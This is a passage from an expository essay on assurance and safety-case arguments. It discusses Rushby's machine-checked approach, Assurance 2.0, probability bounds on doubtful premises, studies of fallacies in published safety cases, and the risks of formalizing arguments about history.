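The name `hazard_report` stands for a document about how engineers looked for hazards. PVS cannot read the document, so a person reads it and, if satisfied, adds `good_doc(hazard_report)` as an axiom. PVS then derives that the system is safe and lists the axioms it used, including every human approval. The derivation is trivial, and Rushby describes safety arguments in general as large but simple. The formal proof is useful because reviewers can remove an approval, run the proof again and see whether the conclusion still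 follows.

Rushby also gives a reason to think epistemic doubt matters more. In 2013, he wrote that all software-related incidents in commercial aircraft had come from faulty system requirements or from a mismatch between system requirements and software requirements, and none from code that failed to meet its own requirements. This supports the advice to concentrate on premises, and it suggests that logical errors in program proofs were not the main danger in aviation.

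### Turning gaps into premises

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, of the consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, later developed these ideas into a method for arguments in ordinary language. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) asks authors to make every step deductive if they can, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If a step has a gap, the author has to fill it with a further claim, called a side-claim, and support it with evidence.

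Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with an example by the NASA engineer Michael Holloway. A teenager, Jon, wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and Jon's father asks for a case that Tim is a safe driver. Jon offers four claims:

- Tim has met all the legal requirements for driving.
- Tim has not had an accident.
- Tim has a reputation for driving safely.
- Nothing in Tim's life is likely to make him drive less safely than usual.

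A bad driver who has been lucky could meet all four conditions. The argument therefore needs a side-claim that anyone who meets them is a safe driver. Jon cannot establish that himself, so Bloomfield and Rushby would have experts on young drivers develop and review a theory of the subject. Other safety cases could also use that theory.

Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), is sceptical of repairing an argument by making it deductive. An engineer can do this by replacing "we searched adequately for hazards" with "we found all the hazards", but this only moves the uncertainty into a premise. In *On the Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015), Rushby deliberately places all uncertainty in the assessment of evidence, so he would agree that it moves. They disagree about whether people will judge the uncertainty better when it is in a premise.

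To help them, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. One measure they recommend, where *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim, is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Suppose engineers claim that their test oracle, which decides whether a test has passed, is reliable because it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, a faulty oracle might have done equally well on the old version. If reliable and faulty oracles each had a 0.9 chance of doing so well, the measure is 0 and the evidence is worthless. If a faulty oracle had only a 0.1 chance, the measure is 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high" over exact numbers. Even an informal comparison can expose a bad claim. For example, "the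 system passed 1,000 tests" is eventually true of almost any system if failures along the way do not count.

They also want authors to look for defeaters, which are specific reasons the argument might fail, and to record how they dealt with each. A separate team can write a countercase arguing that the system is unsafe, to offset the authors' tendency to favour evidence for the conclusion they want.

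### Adding up the doubts

When an argument is deductive, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. For premises *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, this gives

P(conclusion false) ≤ P(*P*₁ false) + P(*P*₂ false) + … + P(*P*ₙ false)

If a safety argument has 20 premises and each has a 0.5% chance of being false, the conclusion has at most a 10% chance of being false. The true figure may be lower, because a system can be safe even if one of the premises is false.

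The bound holds even if the premises depend on each other. Adding the probabilities counts a case in which two premises fail together twice, so the sum can be too high but never too low:

| How the 20 premises fail | Chance that at least one is false |
|---|---|
| never two at once | 10% |
| independently | 9.5% |
| always all together | 0.5% |

Multiplying the chances that each premise is true gives the middle row, but this is correct only if the premises are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example where they are not. One premise is that a computer's tasks cannot take each other's time, and another is that they cannot overwrite each other's memory. The same operating system may enforce both, so one bug could make both false.

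The bound holds even when errors in the premises are dependent, but bad estimates make it unreliable. If a team is equally overconfident about every premise, and the real chance of error is 2% per premise instead of 0.5%, the bound rises from 10% to 40%.

The bound also becomes useless when there are many weak premises. With 20 premises and a 5% doubt about each, it is 100%, which rules nothing out. In Tim's case, a 5% doubt about each of the four claims and a 20% doubt about the side-claim add up to 40%, half of it from the side-claim.

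Bloomfield and Rushby show how quickly doubts add up in a layered argument. If every claim rests on four others and each claim at the bottom has a 1% chance of being false, the upper bound on a claim's chance of being false is 4% one level up, then 16%, then 64%. At the fourth level, the conclusion depends on 256 bottom claims and the sum exceeds 100%. Even if the bottom claims were independent, the chance that all are true would be less than 8%. A real safety case can easily have this many claims, but its conclusion is usually much more credible than that.

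They respond that the numbers are useful mainly for comparison, such as finding the weakest part of a case or deciding where cheaper evidence would do. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence in such arguments, and got implausible results from all 12 by changing the original authors' examples. Bloomfield and Rushby try to avoid some of these problems by applying probabilities only to cases people have already judged sound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems, likewise says the method should allow useful comparisons even if it cannot give an absolute figure. It also cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence.

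Doubt about a claim is different from a failure rate. A 1% chance that some software contains a dangerous fault does not mean that one flight in a hundred will fail. Rushby describes one way to connect the two, for a system with a main channel and a simpler backup. Suppose the main channel fails once in 10,000 demands, a rate engineers can still measure by testing, and there is a 1% chance that the backup has any faults. Even if a faulty backup always failed when needed, the chance of both failing on a given demand would be 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 100, or one in a million.

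### Premises that are only nearly true

Many engineering premises are false if taken literally. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second towards an obstacle 70 metres away, and the argument assumes a friction coefficient of exactly 0.7. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the product of the friction coefficient and the acceleration of gravity, or about 65.6 metres, so the car stops in time. But the coefficient is almost certainly not exactly 0.7, so the chance that this premise is false is close to 100%, and adding up the doubts about the premises doesn't show how likely the car is to stop in time.

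A friction coefficient of 0.699 would make no practical difference, but the original proof does not establish this. That requires a robustness argument, a proof that the conclusion holds for a range of values. In this case, the car stops within 70 metres whenever the coefficient is at least 0.66. Reviewers can then ask whether the coefficient might fall below 0.66, as it would on a wet road, and assign a meaningful probability to the premise that it is at least 0.66.

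Such robustness is not guaranteed. Raising the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 changed the best first decision in the two-decision emissions example, and adding 0.001 to one term made the unstable Higgs potential stable.

Rushby makes a related proposal that safety cases use simple limits instead of detailed simulations. A simulation of a car's brakes may give the exact deceleration in any circumstances, but a safety case may need only the maximum stopping distance, which is easier to be sure of. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend much the same for physics, where a formal proof would make authors state, as a hypothesis, the largest error an approximation may introduce.

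Graydon points out that Rushby's test of removing a premise does not help with questions of degree. If engineers estimate how long a program takes to run, removing the estimate shows that the argument needs it, but not how accurate the estimate has to be.

### Fallacies in real safety cases

Whether formal structure helps depends partly on the kinds of mistakes people make. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), found eight publicly available safety cases and examined three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers independently read each case and marked reasoning they considered faulty, then agreed on a combined list.

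| Safety case | Pages examined | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 |

(The reviewers later agreed that one of the three passages marked in the Swiss case was valid.)

The most common problem was evidence that did not support the claim. The case for closer spacing claimed to have enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but three of its four supporting statements said only that various aspects of the training had been specified. The case for European airspace argued that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, without considering what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft over to those in the next.

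The total of 45 is somewhat higher than the number of separate mistakes, because 15 of the 29 in the first case repeated one faulty inference. That case therefore had about 15 different mistakes. The two reviewers agreed on only 8 of the 45, partly because reviewer A stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times.

This is good evidence that published safety cases can contain poor reasoning, but three cases are too few to show how common it is. The two about airspace were also preliminary, so their authors might have corrected some of the problems later. Greenwell and colleagues did not assess whether any of the systems was unsafe.

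### Would a proof assistant have caught them?

Graydon reviewed the same 45 fallacies and concluded that none of the seven kinds is strictly formal. A formal fallacy, such as using the conclusion as a premise, remains visible if you replace all the terms with meaningless symbols. A machine can find formal fallacies, but it cannot detect that evidence about specifying a training course is the wrong evidence for the course's quality. An author who wanted the proof to succeed could add the rule "if the training has been specified, its design is valid", and the machine would apply it.

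Graydon's example is a fictional Desert Bank. The premises are that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, so a program derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person notices at once that "bank" has two meanings, but the program treats it as one symbol.

The count is limited evidence against formalization. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the steps in safety arguments are often not deductive, and people who write few deductions will make few deductive errors. If people followed Rushby's advice and made every step deductive, they might make more of the mistakes that a machine can catch.

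Graydon also reviewed the case that others had made for formal safety arguments. Graydon searched four digital libraries, found 72 papers whose titles and abstracts looked relevant, and kept 20 after reading them in full. Six of the 20 claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion, but none offered substantial evidence. Eleven proposed putting some of an argument's content into symbolic logic. Only one of these eleven tried to show that real safety cases contain errors a machine could catch, by citing the count by Greenwell and colleagues. Graydon selected the papers alone and would have missed any that used other terms, but the aim was to identify the kinds of proposals people had made, not to calculate a precise percentage.

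Rushby hopes that once a machine has checked an argument's logic, people can examine each premise in isolation. Graydon replies that they also need to see how the argument uses the premise. For example, engineers might measure a program's running time while nothing interrupts it. That figure may be fine if a later calculation adds the interruptions, but it is dangerously low if the argument treats it as the time until the program responds. A reviewer who sees only the premise cannot tell how the argument uses the figure.

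Formal notation can also make these arguments harder to understand for the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who have to read them, since many have never learned symbolic logic. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), who work on machine-checked safety cases, acknowledge that such cases are intended primarily for people. If formalization led some readers to misunderstand the argument, it could cause more errors than it prevented.

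Rushby had anticipated part of this criticism. The 2010 paper called for experiments to test whether formalization helps, and Graydon credits Rushby as the only surveyed author to treat the benefit as a hypothesis that needs testing. Rushby's optimism came from experience with theorem provers, which had repeatedly found flaws in arguments that had seemed obvious. Those arguments were proofs about designs and programs, not safety cases.

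Assurance 2.0 contains a better answer to the 45 fallacies. Its rules would require the airspace case to include a side-claim that the whole airspace is safe if every region is. The writers would have to defend this claim, and someone would probably ask about handovers. But this rule is about how people write arguments, and it would work on paper too. Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training engineers and managers with these ideas, and planned to evaluate the method in ways Graydon had suggested. Graydon's proposals include comparing how long reviewers take to look for all fallacies with how long others take when they can leave the formal ones to a machine, and measuring how well people from different professions understand formal and informal versions of the same argument.

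### Premises that contradict each other

A machine cannot determine whether a premise is true, but it can sometimes show that a set of premises cannot all be true. This matters in Rushby's scheme because reviewers record their approval by adding axioms, which may conflict. If they approve one report that a sensor always responds within 10 milliseconds and another that it never responds in less than 20, PVS can prove any statement, as Lean could from the conflicting axioms about a photon's mass.

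A contradiction also exposes bad estimates. If 20 premises cannot all be true, at least one is false, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 100%. A reviewer who gave each a 0.5% chance of being false, for a total of 10%, has badly misjudged at least one.

The best-known discovery of this kind concerns a proof of God's existence that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote down around 1970, based on axioms about "positive" properties. Philosophers discussed the proof for decades. In 2013, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave the axioms to the automated theorem prover LEO-II, which derived a contradiction from them. Understanding the prover's output took considerable work, including a reconstruction in Isabelle.

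The contradiction comes from Gödel's definition of an essence of a thing as a property that entails every property the thing has. The definition did not require the thing to have the essence itself. Nothing can have the property of not being identical to itself, so it is vacuously true that anything with this property has every other property. The property is therefore an essence of everything.

Gödel also defined a thing as existing necessarily if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. By this definition, a thing could exist necessarily only if something were not identical to itself, so necessary existence is impossible. But one of Gödel's axioms is that necessary existence is a positive property, and the others imply that every positive property is possible. If a positive property were impossible, it would entail its own opposite, so both would be positive, which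 the axioms forbid.

The logician Dana Scott had used a version of the proof in which a thing must have its own essence. That requirement removes the contradiction, and a program confirmed that Scott's premises are consistent by finding an example in which they all hold. They still imply that everything true is necessarily true, which few people would accept. A proof assistant can derive such consequences, but a person has to decide whether to reject the premises because of them.

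Rushby has checked an older argument for God's existence with PVS, and uses it to explain how a safety case differs from a formal proof. The proof is correct, but because its conclusion is surprising, most readers will examine its premises very closely. A claim that a braking system is safe is much less surprising, so readers may not examine its premises as closely.

Computers can also help check some premises against the world. If a safety argument assumes that no more than two components fail at once, a monitoring program can watch for a third failure while the system is running. Rushby suggests generating such monitors automatically from the formal premises. A monitor can warn the operators that the argument no longer applies, though possibly too late to prevent an accident.

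### Proofs about history

Krippendorf and colleagues warn that formalization could have negative value in fields such as history, because it "gives the impression of trust without actually providing it". They chose history because its events have many causes that are hard to model and can't be deduced from general laws. AI makes this false impression more likely, because it can produce something that looks like a formalization of almost any argument.

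Suppose someone starts from the premises that countries always join their allies' wars, that Italy was allied with Germany in 1914, and that Germany went to war that year. Lean would accept a proof that Italy joined the war on Germany's side. But Italy stayed neutral in 1914 and joined the other side in 1915. Anyone can look up this outcome, but the conclusion of a similar proof about why a war began, or what would have happened without it, couldn't be checked this way.

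Safety cases can include premises of this kind too. The Swiss safety case concerns whether a layer of clay can safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. It assumes that anyone who disturbs the site will have present-day or moderately more advanced technology. Greenwell and colleagues found it hard to imagine how the safety case could have avoided this assumption, but noted that unforeseen inventions could make the analysis irrelevant.
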